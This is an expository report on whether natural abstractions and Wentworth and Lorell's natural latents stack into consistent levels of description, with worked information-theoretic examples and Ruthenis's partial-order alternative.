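# Whether Natural Abstractions Form a Consistent Hierarchy of Levels

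## What an embedded agent needs from several levels of description

A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that many different minds should converge on, however they are built. The usual example is temperature, which anyone predicting how a gas will behave ends up tracking instead of its individual molecules. The idea belongs to agent foundations, a branch of AI alignment research that studies what agents, goals and world-models are. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has worked on natural abstractions for years, more recently with David Lorell. The best-developed formal version of the idea is their "natural latent", an object from probability theory.

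Most of the mathematics deals with one summary at a time, but people usually use several. A doctor thinks about molecules when choosing a drug, about cells when reading a biopsy and about the whole patient when deciding whether to operate, and expects the three descriptions to fit together. The question of whether natural abstractions form levels like these, each consistent with the next, comes from work on agents that are part of the world they reason about.

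### Why one description is not enough

In *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game from the outside, seeing it through a screen, and can hold the entire game in his head along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside her environment, so she is smaller than it and has no room for an accurate and detailed model of it. She also has to model herself, since she is part of the world, but a fully detailed self-model would be as big as she is, and "an agent can't fit inside its own head" (MIRI, *Embedded World-Models*, the web version of the relevant chapter).

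This is a problem for the standard account of rational belief, in which a Bayesian reasoner starts with a large collection of hypotheses, each a complete way the world could be, and drops the ones that the evidence contradicts. Emmy cannot store even one such hypothesis, so the true world is missing from her collection and the usual guarantees no longer hold. Demski and Garrabrant write that beliefs may then swing back and forth forever, estimates of unobserved variables may be bad, and the search for causal structure may fail. A coarse description of the world consists of unobserved variables and causal structure, so these problems affect coarse models too.

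An agent smaller than the universe might still have a true model of it. The laws of physics might fit on a page, and Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent could know those laws and the initial state of the universe while being able to work out the consequences only very roughly. But this knowledge would hardly help the agent, because it would still need a less computationally demanding way to think about everyday objects such as furniture.

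An embedded agent therefore needs what Demski and Garrabrant call high-level models, "models which involve things like tables and chairs". A harder problem is multi-level modelling, or how high-level and low-level reasoning relate to each other and to the levels between them. Demski and Garrabrant picture the agent with several Bayes nets (diagrams of which variables depend directly on which) that describe the same world with different degrees of accuracy. Limited processing power forces the agent to use the crude ones most of the time, and it has to decide when to switch to a more accurate one. The models do not correspond exactly, so the agent needs translations between them. They may also contradict each other. That may be harmless, since everyone understands that a coarse model is an approximation, or it may mean that one of the models is wrong and needs revising. Demski and Garrabrant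 think standard probability theory does not give a good account of any of this.

A wooden table that weighs twenty kilograms contains roughly 10²⁷ atoms. One level up, it has five pieces, a top and four legs. Each piece needs three numbers for its position and three for its orientation, which makes thirty in total. One level higher, the table is a single object, and six numbers are enough. This works because glue holds each leg in place relative to the top, so anyone who knows the table's shape and the position and orientation of one piece can work out where the others are. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth similarly counts about six parameters for a water bottle made up of a mole of particles.

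Suppose someone wants to put a heavy crate on a table. In the table-level model the crate is safe, because sturdy tables hold crates. In the piece-level model one leg has a loose joint and the crate will fall. The two models give different answers to the same question, so the agent needs some way to notice that it should look at the pieces here. It doesn't need to look at the atoms, though they would matter if it wanted to know why the glue gave way.

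The mismatch is worse when it affects the agent's goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent whose goal refers to the entities in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. For example, an agent told to protect a table does not know what to protect if its new model contains atoms but no tables. De Blanc argued that the agent must settle this before it can plan at all. Demski and Garrabrant add that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models. They see a danger in this but also a benefit, because nobody defined the value of a table in terms of atoms, so people can go on valuing tables when the theory of atoms changes. They leave open what should happen to values when the high-level model itself changes.

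### Wentworth's proposal

In 2019, Wentworth's essay *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* proposed that most problems of embedded agency are really problems of abstraction, and that a good theory of abstraction would solve them more or less as a by-product. The essay presents this as an intuition, without proof. Wentworth uses "abstraction" to mean throwing information away while keeping the ability to predict some aspects of the system reliably. A street map of New York leaves out potholes, power lines and street widths, but people can still use it to estimate distances well. A logic gate on a chip treats both 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts as zero, and its output is still nearly always correct.

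Wentworth then lists what such a theory would have to do. It should identify which questions can be answered by maps made in a given way, and translate questions about the territory into questions about the map and back. It should also identify the questions that a map much smaller than its territory can answer, and construct the map that discards as much as possible while still answering them. The last requirement is the one that bears on levels. The theory should explain how an agent can consistently use several maps together when they support different queries. His example is a construction crew that needs both a street map and a map of the water mains to decide where to dig.

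The street map and the water-main map are harder to fit into a hierarchy than the table, because neither can be made by summarising the other. The crew can combine them only because both refer to the same ground, so a given street corner has a place on each. A theory that covered only stacks of descriptions, each a summary of the one beneath it, would not help the crew.

Wentworth postponed the case where a map changes the territory it describes, as when a traffic map sends every driver down the same empty road and fills it. He expected a theory of ordinary maps to extend naturally to such cases. A commenter on the essay was less sure, and suggested that self-reference might change what kind of thing a belief is. If so, simplifications that seem harmless for ordinary maps could be mistakes. Wentworth continued with the ordinary case in a series of posts, *Abstraction 2020*, much of it about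 causal models and about which information survives at a distance. Natural latents came out of this work.

### Entropy, independence and latents

The definition of a natural latent uses three ideas from probability. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A choice among eight equally likely outcomes has three bits of entropy because three yes-or-no questions identify the outcome, and a coin with two heads has none. The general formula is H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), summed over the possible values x of the variable X. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. It is zero exactly when X determines Y.

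Two variables are independent when learning one does not change the odds on the other. Often two variables are dependent but become independent once a third is known. Suppose a bent coin with an unknown bias comes up heads on its first nine tosses. A sensible observer now expects heads on the tenth. If the observer then learns the exact bias, the nine tosses no longer affect the prediction for the tenth. The tosses are conditionally independent given the bias, or equivalently, the bias screens off each toss from the rest.

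The bias is also a latent variable, or latent. Nobody observes it directly, but the observer includes it in a model to explain the tosses, which are the observables. Different observers can make identical predictions about the observables while using quite different latents, so the claim that minds converge on the same latents needs an argument.

### The natural latent, and a gas

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider a latent Λ over a set of observables X₁, …, Xₙ and impose two conditions on it. Mediation requires the observables to be independent of one another given Λ:

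P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

Redundancy requires each observable alone to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = … = fₙ(Xₙ) for some functions f₁, …, fₙ. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent over those observables.

The two conditions constrain Λ in opposite directions. Mediation requires Λ to contain everything the observables have in common, so with two observables, a complete copy of X₁ satisfies it. Redundancy requires Λ to contain nothing peculiar to any one observable. A constant satisfies this condition because it can be computed from anything. To satisfy both, Λ must summarize all the shared information and contain nothing else.

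In practice neither condition holds exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the failure in bits. For redundancy, the approximation error is the largest of the entropies H(Λ|Xᵢ), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing a single observable. For mediation, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. With two observables, this is the number of bits of information X₁ still gives about X₂ when Λ is already known. In one of their examples, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails predominated, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves her only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. "Mostly heads" is therefore very nearly redundant across the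 two batches. But it is a poor mediator, because a coin that lands mostly heads might do so 55 or 95 times in a hundred, and one batch still gives a good deal of information about which.

Their standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container of known size. The observables are the detailed states of separate small chunks of the gas, meaning the position and velocity of every molecule in each chunk. Redundancy holds because every chunk has the same temperature and is big enough to determine it. A cubic millimetre of ordinary air has about 10¹⁶ molecules, so their average energy of motion fixes the temperature to within a few parts in a billion. Mediation holds because, once the temperature is known, the exact motions in one chunk give no information about those in another, provided the two are not too close together.

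The reason is chaos, as Wentworth argues most fully in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), his yearly account of the research programme. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer who starts with even the slightest uncertainty soon has no usable information about individual molecules. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain useful, because collisions cannot change them. This is true for a superintelligence as well as a chemistry student, since it depends on the gas and hardly at all on the observer. Temperature therefore has a claim to be natural that an arbitrary statistic of the molecules lacks.

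Even here, the result depends on choosing chunks as the observables. If the observables are single molecules, redundancy fails, because the speed of one molecule gives almost no information about the temperature. A weaker condition handles some cases of this kind. A weak natural latent must still satisfy mediation, but it only has to be determined by the observables that remain when any one is left out. The bias of a die is approximately a weak natural latent over a thousand rolls, because any 999 of them give about the same estimate, though a single roll gives almost no information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell prefer to group the rolls into two batches of 500 and use the stronger condition, because the error bounds are better.

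Some sets of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the observables satisfy a strict constraint (in the gas, that all chunks have the same temperature) and are independent given the value of the constrained quantity (here, the temperature). Three tosses of a bent coin with unknown bias are correlated but have no natural latent. They satisfy no such constraint, because any combination of heads and tails can occur.

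### Five tests for a hierarchy

The definition takes a set of observables and either yields a summary of them or doesn't, but it doesn't mention levels. To build a hierarchy, one would treat the summaries as observables, look for a summary of those, and repeat. Five tests determine whether the result counts as a set of consistent levels.

First, a summary has to exist at the next level up. The position of the table is a good summary of the positions of its five pieces. If someone sawed the table apart and carried the pieces to five different houses, their positions would have nothing in common. The only summary would be the empty one, and the hierarchy would stop there. It can also stop as it does with the bent coin, where the lower-level items are related but you can't learn how from any single one.

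Going from atoms to pieces and then from pieces to table should also give the same result as going directly from atoms to table. It may not, because a summary that is complete for its own level can omit information needed at the level above. For example, if ten people in one room have an average age of 20 and ninety people in the next room have an average age of 60, the average of the two averages is 40, but the average age of all hundred people is 56. The room averages leave out the head counts, which aren't needed to describe each room but are needed to calculate the overall average.

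A level should also predict its own future without lower-level detail. If Y is the state of the coarse level and X the full detail, then once today's Y is known, today's X should not improve the prediction of tomorrow's Y. The gas passes this test with energy, particle count and volume, and the table passes as long as its joints hold. Natural latents give only partial help with this test. Wentworth says in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that they may identify which variables belong in the high-level laws but reveal little about the laws themselves. He also says that nobody yet knows how to efficiently sample a realistic low-level state that matches a given high-level one. An agent would have to do this whenever it switched from thinking about the table to thinking about its atoms.

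An agent that acts needs to predict the effects of its interventions as well as what it will observe. A barometer's needle predicts storms, but pushing the needle doesn't cause one. Interventions therefore have to match across levels, so that a change in the coarse model has the same consequences there as the corresponding change has in the fine model. Wentworth stated this requirement in 2019, when he wrote that counterfactual queries on the map should correspond to counterfactuals on the territory. But one coarse change usually corresponds to many fine ones. For example, a gas can be made ten degrees warmer by heating it in a rigid box or by compressing it with a piston, and the resulting pressure is different. A model whose only variables are temperature and pressure therefore can't determine what warming the gas will do unless volume is added.

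Last, two agents should arrive at the same levels, as the word "natural" implies. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth states the natural abstraction hypothesis as three claims: many kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones humans use, and they mostly come from information that remains relevant at a distance. For a single level, Wentworth and Lorell proved that a natural latent translates into the terms of any other agent that makes the same predictions about the same observables and whose own latent mediates between those observables. But the agents must already agree on how to divide the world into observables, and in a hierarchy they must agree again at every step. Someone who divides a table into top and legs and someone who divides it into wood, screws and varnish may both have sound summaries but build different hierarchies from them. Some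 people also doubt the convergence itself. A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 update argued that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the architecture of the mind that has them, and so be natural for humans but much less so for an AI.

### Nested levels or separate summaries

Natural abstractions may nest, and the best general reason to think so has to do with distance. In the interview, Wentworth pictures a series of spheres in spacetime, one inside another, around some patch of the world. Influence travels only locally, so anything an observer outside a large sphere can learn about the centre must first have crossed the smaller ones. The information that matters far away is therefore part of the information that matters close by, and the best summary for distant purposes can be computed from the best summary for near ones. This nesting comes from the way influence spreads rather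 than from anyone's taste in concepts. The table fits the pattern, since its position matters from across the room and the wobble in its leg also matters at arm's length.

The other answer is that there are many good summaries with no general relation among them. The spheres give a hierarchy along one direction only. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, gave the example of a house with two directional antennas, one beaming out *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that different directions can yield different abstractions. An observer in each beam has an excellent summary of what reaches them from the house, but neither summary is a coarser version of the other. The same is roughly true of the street map and the water-main map. On this view, a natural latent depends on which observables someone chose, other choices give different latents or none, and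 the neat hierarchy from atoms to societies is a textbook convention.

An agent could manage without a consistent stack of levels. It could keep a large collection of summaries, use each for the questions it suits, and go back to the details of one small patch of the world whenever two of them disagreed. But it could need many more translations. Twenty levels in a stack need nineteen, one between each level and the next, whereas twenty unrelated summaries need up to 190 if the agent wants to check every pair. The agent would also have more to revise when it learned better physics. With a stack, it can replace the bottom level, repair the one translation between that level and the next, and leave its concept of a table (and its wish to protect the table) unchanged. Without a stack, it has to recheck every summary that referred to the old physics to find out which ones still mean anything.

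## Taking a natural latent of natural latents

The most direct way to build levels is to sort the observables into groups, find a natural latent for each group, and then look for a natural latent over those latents. How well this works depends on how much of the one-level theory, which consists mainly of two theorems, still holds when the process is repeated.

### What holds at one level

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that every observable determines on its own a "redund". Their first theorem is that a mediator always determines a redund over the same observables. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, they are independent given Λ, so Λ must contain everything they have in common. That includes any redund R, because R can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone.

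The approximate version counts the bits that leak. Someone who knows Λ may still be unsure of R. Looking at X₁ would remove part of that uncertainty, and what remained would be at most H(R|X₁). The part that X₁ removes is information about R, and X₂ nearly fixes R. That part therefore can't be larger than the information X₁ gives about X₂ (the mediation error) plus H(R|X₂). Adding these up gives

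H(R|Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂),

where I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) is the number of bits X₁ still gives about X₂ once Λ is known. Wentworth and Lorell write the bound as one mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

In Carol's case, R is whether heads or tails predominated in her first 1,000 tosses, and Λ is the bias of the coin. The mediation error is zero, and the redundancy error is the 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R that remain given the second batch. The theorem therefore guarantees that, given the bias, the uncertainty about R is at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines R exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors is nonzero, and tracking them separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. Calculated directly, the uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

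A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so by the theorem, every other mediator determines it and it determines every other redund. This makes it the smallest mediator and the largest redund. So two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, and can differ only in how they label the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

The second theorem covers translation between two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and whose latents both mediate between those variables. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, because Bob's is a mediator and the first theorem applies. The converse also holds, so only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob may have an odd but legitimate model whose latent is a complete copy of X₁, in which case Alice's latent must be a function of X₁.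 Bob could equally have copied X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which is the redundancy condition.

Both theorems assume a given division into observables and concern a single level. Wentworth and Lorell do not prove any results about Alice summarising her summaries.

### Two pistons

Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) gives a two-level example in which two pistons, each containing gas near equilibrium, push against each other. Within one piston, the natural latent is the temperature, pressure and density together, because any chunk of gas reveals these quantities for the rest and the chunks are otherwise independent. (Any two would do, since the ideal gas law gives the third.) Across the two pistons, the natural latent is the pressure alone, because the forces balance, so the pressures have to match, but the temperatures and densities can differ.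 If the pistons exchanged heat and didn't push on each other, it would be the temperature.

The pistons look like a small hierarchy, with many chunks at the bottom, two sets of gas variables in the middle and one pressure at the top. But Wentworth and Lorell use them to illustrate that different parts of the world have different natural latents. They come closest to discussing hierarchies with many levels in an aside about laws. Police, courts and citizens all carry information about what the law is, so redundancy holds. But they write that for things as abstract as laws, independence "usually involves conditioning on a whole stack of lower-level things", and they do not discuss this further.

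In the essay, a latent can also be natural conditional on background information. For example, a chair's position and orientation are a natural latent over its parts if we ignore sound and heat or, more precisely, if we already know the chair's vibrations and temperature. This flexibility is useful, but it makes levels harder to compare because two latents may be natural given different background information.

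There is no published theorem about stacks, so the derivation in the next few paragraphs starts from the definitions and uses only standard facts about entropy.

### Redundancy adds up

Let X be one observable, Λ the latent of its group and T the latent over all the group latents. Someone who sees X can work out Λ, with some error, and then work out T from Λ, with some further error. The total is at most the sum:

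H(T|X) ≤ H(Λ|X) + H(T|Λ).

Redundancy passes down a stack of any number of levels in the same way, with an error that grows in proportion to that number. With six levels and an error of 0.1 bits at each, a single observable at the bottom may leave 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the top.

How bad that is depends on how much information the top contains. If the top is a single yes-or-no fact, 0.1 bits of uncertainty means guessing wrong about 1.3 per cent of the time, and 0.6 bits means guessing wrong about 15 per cent of the time. The sum is also a worst case. If the fact has an independent 1.3 per cent chance of flipping at each of the six steps, the uncertainty at the end is only about 0.38 bits.

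### Mediation needs something more

For mediation, take two groups of observables, A and B, with latents α and β. T is the natural latent over α and β. By definition α and β are independent given T. But a high-level model is supposed to account for the relation between the groups themselves, so A and B should be independent given T too. If each latent is an exact function of what lies beneath it, the information that A and B share beyond T splits into three parts:

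I(A; B | T) = I(α; β | T) + I(A; B | α) + I(α; B | β).

None of the three terms can be negative, so their sum is zero only if each of them is zero. The first is zero because T is natural. The other two are zero exactly when each group's latent screens off its group from the other. The details of A that α leaves out then give no information about B, and the same holds with the groups exchanged. With more than two groups, each latent has to screen off its own group from all the rest.

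The definition of α does not ensure this. The agent finds α by looking only at how the members of A relate to one another. A latent can therefore perfectly summarize the relationships within its group and still omit information relevant to neighbouring groups.

The pistons satisfy the condition, because the only thing that crosses the boundary is force. A version with independent coin flips makes this easy to check. Let t, g, h, n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ be independent fair bits, and let

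X₁ = (t, g, n₁), X₂ = (t, g, n₂), X₃ = (t, h, n₃), X₄ = (t, h, n₄).

Here t corresponds to the common pressure, g and h to the temperatures on the two sides, and the n's to the private motions of each chunk. The group {X₁, X₂} has the natural latent (t, g), and {X₃, X₄} has (t, h). The natural latent over those two latents is t. Each group latent screens off its group because it omits only private noise, and the two groups are independent given t.

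No natural latent exists over all four observables. They all contain only t, and once t is known, X₁ and X₂ still share g. A mediator for all four has to determine g, but X₃ contains no information about g. The mediation and redundancy errors of any candidate therefore add up to at least one bit, so allowing small errors doesn't help. There is a weak natural latent, (t, g, h), which can be recovered from any three of the observables. But it combines all the shared information into one variable and doesn't record that only X₁ and X₂ share g, so the stack is a better description here than any single summary.

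### A stack that loses a bit

Now let a, b, u, v and w be independent fair bits, and let

X₁ = (a, u), X₂ = (a, v), X₃ = (b, u), X₄ = (b, w).

For example, four children might come from two homes. The first two are siblings from home a, and the other two are siblings from home b. The first and third attend school u, while their siblings go elsewhere.

Grouping by family gives the latents a and b, each an exact natural latent of its pair. At the next level, a and b are independent, so their natural latent is empty. The agent concludes that the two families have nothing in common, but they share one bit, u. If a child in the first family brings home a cold from school, that is evidence about the second family, but the model built from a and b cannot use that evidence. In the formula above, the missing bit is the middle term, I(A; B | α).

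Every step here satisfies the definition with no approximation error, so an agent that checked each level separately would find nothing wrong. It could discover the loss only by going back to the children and testing whether *a* screens off the first pair from the second. If it had discarded the details to save memory, it could no longer run that test.

Regrouping gives a rival first level but doesn't recover everything:

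| Pairs | Latents of the pairs | Top latent | What the pairs share beyond the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁X₂ and X₃X₄ | a, b | none | 1 bit (u) |
| X₁X₃ and X₂X₄ | u, none | none | 2 bits (a, b) |
| X₁X₄ and X₂X₃ | none, none | none | 3 bits (a, b, u) |

Pairing by family loses the least information, but no pairing fully captures both family and school because the two groupings cut across each other. Condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of how to sort information into many latents, also covers this example.

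For everyday categories, Wentworth and Lorell compare finding the groups to clustering. Whether an animal is a dog is a latent over its own features (fur, bark, genome), and the general properties of dogs are a latent over large samples of dogs. Each depends on the other, so a learner guesses which animals are dogs, estimates what dogs are like, uses the estimate to improve the guess, and repeats. They expect this to settle on one of a small number of solutions that mostly agree. A commenter objected that anyone who knows to look at fur and genomes has already partly formed the concept. The four children are an awkward case for either view, because "same family" and "same school" are both good groupings and the observables contain no error that would lead a learner to switch from one to the other.

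Physical groupings are often less ambiguous. Wentworth and Lorell note that in a gas or a magnet, many ways of choosing well-separated chunks give approximately the same latent. Screening off also holds more easily there, because the outside world usually responds to a few totals rather than to individual molecules, especially when the two levels differ widely in scale.

### What survives a change of grouping

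The grouping affects the middle of a stack but not the top, as long as exact natural latents exist at every step. In the piston example, pairing X₁ with X₃ and X₂ with X₄ puts chunks from different pistons together. Each pair has t as its natural latent, and the latent over the two copies of t is again t. In the example with the children, all three pairings end with an empty top.

This follows from the first theorem. Let R be anything that every observable at the bottom determines. Each group latent mediates within its group, so it determines R. That makes R a redund over the group latents, and since T mediates between those, T determines R. Every observable also determines T, so T is the largest piece of information that can be read from each observable on its own. This description doesn't refer to the groups, so summarising in two steps gives the same top as summarising in one, if the one-step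 summary exists.

The same argument shows that a latent can be at the top of a stack only if every observable at the bottom already contains it. If the observables are atoms, almost nothing meets that condition, because you can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. Exact stacking can add intermediate levels, as it did for the pistons, but it can't create a high-level concept that was absent from some of the parts.

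### Whether two agents build the same stack

Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the raw observables and sort them into the same groups. If all their latents are exact, they agree at every level, because their group latents determine each other and so the next latents are defined over equivalent variables. If they sort the observables differently, they still agree at the top level, but their intermediate latents may share no information. For example, someone who groups the children only by home has a and b, someone who groups them only by school has u, and neither description contains any information about the other.

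With approximate latents, the guarantee of agreement weakens at each higher level. Suppose every latent has a redundancy error and a mediation error of 0.1 bits. By the first theorem, Bob's latent for a group determines Alice's to within 0.3 bits. Alice's second-level latent can be determined from her own group latents with an error of 0.1 bits, and so from Bob's with an error of up to 0.4. Applying the theorem again gives a bound of 0.1 + 2 × 0.4, or 0.9 bits. The bound is 2.1 bits at the third level and 18.9 at the sixth. It more than doubles with each level because the theorem counts the redundancy error twice. These are upper bounds, so actual agreement could be much closer. But if the top-level latents contain only a few bits, a bound of 18.9 bits doesn't guarantee any agreement.

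This reasoning works only because Alice and Bob agree exactly about the bottom level. We can't take the simpler route of treating their second-level variables as new observables and reapplying the translation theorem, because the theorem requires both agents to have the same probability distribution over the observables. At the second level, their distributions are only similar, and similar distributions don't always have similar natural latents, as Wentworth and Lorell showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

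The counterexample is a communication channel that takes in a million random bits. If the channel works, the output is an exact copy of the input, so the natural latent between them is the million-bit message. If it is broken, the output is unrelated noise and the natural latent is empty. Alice is almost sure that the channel works and assigns a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to it being broken. Bob is equally sure that it is broken.

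The two agents' distributions are only about 50 bits apart in either direction by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also used to measure the mediation error. Each agent's latent is natural to within roughly a billionth of a bit under that agent's own beliefs, yet the two latents differ by a million bits. A longer message makes this difference arbitrarily large relative to the divergence between the distributions, so no theorem can bound the difference between two agents' latents by the divergence between their beliefs.

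It is debatable whether this is a defect. A commenter on the post replied that a little evidence sometimes should change how one sees a whole system, as when one well-designed experiment decides between two theories of the brain. Alice and Bob also disagree strongly in the ordinary sense, since each is almost certain that the other is wrong. By contrast, if two agents' group latents differ only through small errors, their variables match most of the time, so the doubling bound applies and the million-bit gap cannot arise. The danger is greater when agents already differ at the lowest level about some rare condition, such as whether a link between two parts of a system works, because one agent may then have a level that the other lacks.

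Another commenter suggested that a realistic agent would keep separate models of the working and broken channels, with a probability for each, rather than force both possibilities into one latent. Wentworth and Lorell look for a remedy in resampling, which means redrawing each observable at random from its distribution given the others. The redrawn copies contain little besides shared information and noise, and they form a natural latent whose errors are competitive with the best available. In the channel example, the agents' resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits, on average, on what a given value of the latent implies about the message.

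A month later they added a general bound for resampled latents, which they called mediocre because it grows with the number of observables. It is therefore most useful for levels that combine a few large groups. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, from August 2024, proves a related theorem. If a latent stays natural when the weights on several distributions change, it is natural over each of those distributions. The theorem was motivated by the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car, and a question of this kind has to be answered for any level above individual objects.

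### Latents with noise in them

So far, the observables have determined each latent, at least approximately. Wentworth and Lorell call such latents deterministic. Their earlier work used a looser, "stochastic" definition. A stochastic natural latent still has to mediate, but redundancy requires only that once either observable is known, the other gives no further information about the latent, which may remain uncertain.

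Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs up and a person gets goose pimples below the same threshold temperature. The mirror and the skin are independent given the temperature, and once the mirror's state is known, the skin gives no more information about the temperature. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent, even though the mirror doesn't reveal its exact value. The corresponding deterministic latent is whether the temperature is above or below the threshold.

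The difference matters for stacking because the sum of redundancy errors starts from H(Λ|X), the uncertainty about a group's latent after seeing one observable. This uncertainty can be large for a stochastic latent even when the latent meets its definition perfectly. For example, an agent could attach a random number to every summary and still satisfy the stochastic conditions. If two agents did this, their latents would not determine each other, so the agents would have no common set of variables on which to build a second level.

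In the exact case the noise is easy to remove, because an exact stochastic latent exists only if the possible values of the observables fall into separate blocks, and the block's label is then a deterministic natural latent. For the approximate case, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". The proof combined resampling with a search for latents whose errors could not all be improved at once. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they worked through the proof for about twenty hours, hoping to tighten its bound, and found a fatal flaw in one step.

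The failed proof does not undermine the theorems of the 2025 paper, because they use the deterministic definition throughout. Wentworth and Lorell had switched to that definition because it gives cleaner guarantees, and they had relied on the proof to show that the switch lost no generality.

In August 2026 Lorell proved the result for two observables, and the Lean proof assistant has checked the proof. For any stochastic latent, there is a deterministic latent whose mediation error and two redundancy errors add up to at most a fixed constant times the same sum for the stochastic latent. The constant was originally 1,771. Other people, working with AI systems, have since lowered it to 96 and proved a version for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number. Numerical experiments suggest that the best possible constant for two observables is close to 2.

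The size of that constant matters in practice for a stack of latents, because every level that starts out stochastic needs its own conversion. If a latent's errors total 0.01 bits, a constant of 2 guarantees a deterministic replacement with errors of at most 0.02 bits. A constant of 96 guarantees only that the errors are at most 0.96 bits, which is more information than many useful yes-or-no facts contain.

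A commenter on the August 2025 post proposed instead that the agent add each natural latent it finds to the list of variables and keep the originals, so that later latents could draw on both. For the four children, a and b join the list while X₁ and X₃ stay on it, so the agent can still find the school they share. This produces several overlapping summaries instead of a stack with one per group, and the agent has to keep enough of the lower level to find them.

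## Splitting shared information into a partial order of concepts

An agent that keeps several overlapping summaries still has to know how they relate. In September 2025, Thane Ruthenis, an agent-foundations researcher, proposed a way to organise them. Ruthenis's larger aim, described in *Research Agenda* (2025), is to compress a complete record of the world into a model that people can read, with general concepts at the top and details at the bottom. The shortest lossless description never repeats information, so whatever several parts of the world have in common gets its own variable.

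### Six people and a city

The procedure in Ruthenis's *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* begins by listing every subset of the observables. For each subset, it defines a variable containing everything that all the members share. Anything shared by all members of a large subset is also shared by the members of any smaller subset inside it, so the next step removes from each variable anything that a larger subset's variable already holds. Many variables are now empty, and the procedure deletes them. It then orders the rest, placing one variable above another if its subset contains the other's.

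In one of Ruthenis's examples, six people live in the same city. This report calls them Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev, Ema and Finn. Ana, Ben and Chloe work for a company, while Chloe, Dev and Ema belong to a political movement. Finn has no job and isn't involved in politics. The state of the city (A) affects all six, and its economic and social life (B) affects everyone but Finn. C is what the company adds for its staff, D is what the movement adds for its members, and U₁ to U₆ are each person's private details.

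| Subset | What all members share | What is left after removal |
|---|---|---|
| All six | A | A |
| All but Finn | A, B | B |
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | A, B, C | C |
| Chloe, Dev, Ema | A, B, D | D |
| Ana, Dev | A, B | nothing |
| Ana | A, B, C, U₁ | U₁ |

Six people form 63 non-empty subsets, but only ten of the variables remain. If those ten are independent fair bits, describing each person separately takes 23 bits in total, while the ten variables describe all six people in 10 bits.

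Ruthenis calls the survivors "abstraction factors" because they are ingredients of concepts and may mean little alone. C is only the information that someone who already knows A and B must add to get the state of the company, so the concept of the company is A, B and C together.

The procedure also handles the four children from two homes, where a stack of natural latents lost the bit for the school. It finds a for the first pair of siblings, b for the second, u for the two children at the same school, and v and w for the children who go elsewhere. It loses no information, because a child can belong to both a family and a school. But the result is a partial order, in which some pairs of concepts, such as the family and the school, have no ranking.

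### What becomes of levels

Natural latents reappear when some of the factors are held fixed. Suppose an observer already knows A, B and D. Then Ana, Ben and Chloe vary only in C and their private details. The observer can learn C from any one of them, and the three are independent given C, so C is a natural latent over them. C and D together are not a natural latent over any group of these people, because only Chloe contains both.

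Along any chain in this order, summarising in steps gives the same answer as summarising all at once. The company's state (A, B, C) determines the state of economic and social life (A, B), which determines the state of the city (A). Skipping the middle step gives the same A.

However, the chains have different lengths. Ana's runs through her private life, the company, the economy and the city, while Finn's has only his private life and the city. Ruthenis expects this "uneven stacking" in the real world too, since Earth has cells, organisms and societies and Mars does not. An agent therefore can't move its whole picture of the world up one level by tolerating a little more error everywhere. Some philosophers of science have reached the same conclusion through different arguments.

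Chloe is part of two high-level systems, the company and the movement, which may have nothing to do with each other. Given A and B, the state of the company gives no information about the movement. Ruthenis compares her to the neurons in language models that respond to several unrelated things. This independence is convenient for an agent with limited memory, because it needs only the factors above Ana to predict her and can ignore the movement.

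### Two gaps in the construction

The example works because each person is made up of separate bits. Ruthenis acknowledges assuming that functions of the observables can separate information in this way, but the assumption can fail even in simple cases. Suppose a product is equally likely to be a book, a doll or a toy car. Two shop assistants know which it is, and a third knows only whether it is a toy. All three share the information about whether it is a toy, which is 0.92 bits, and the first two share the full answer, which is 1.58 bits. Subtracting leaves 0.67 bits for which toy it is, if it is a toy.

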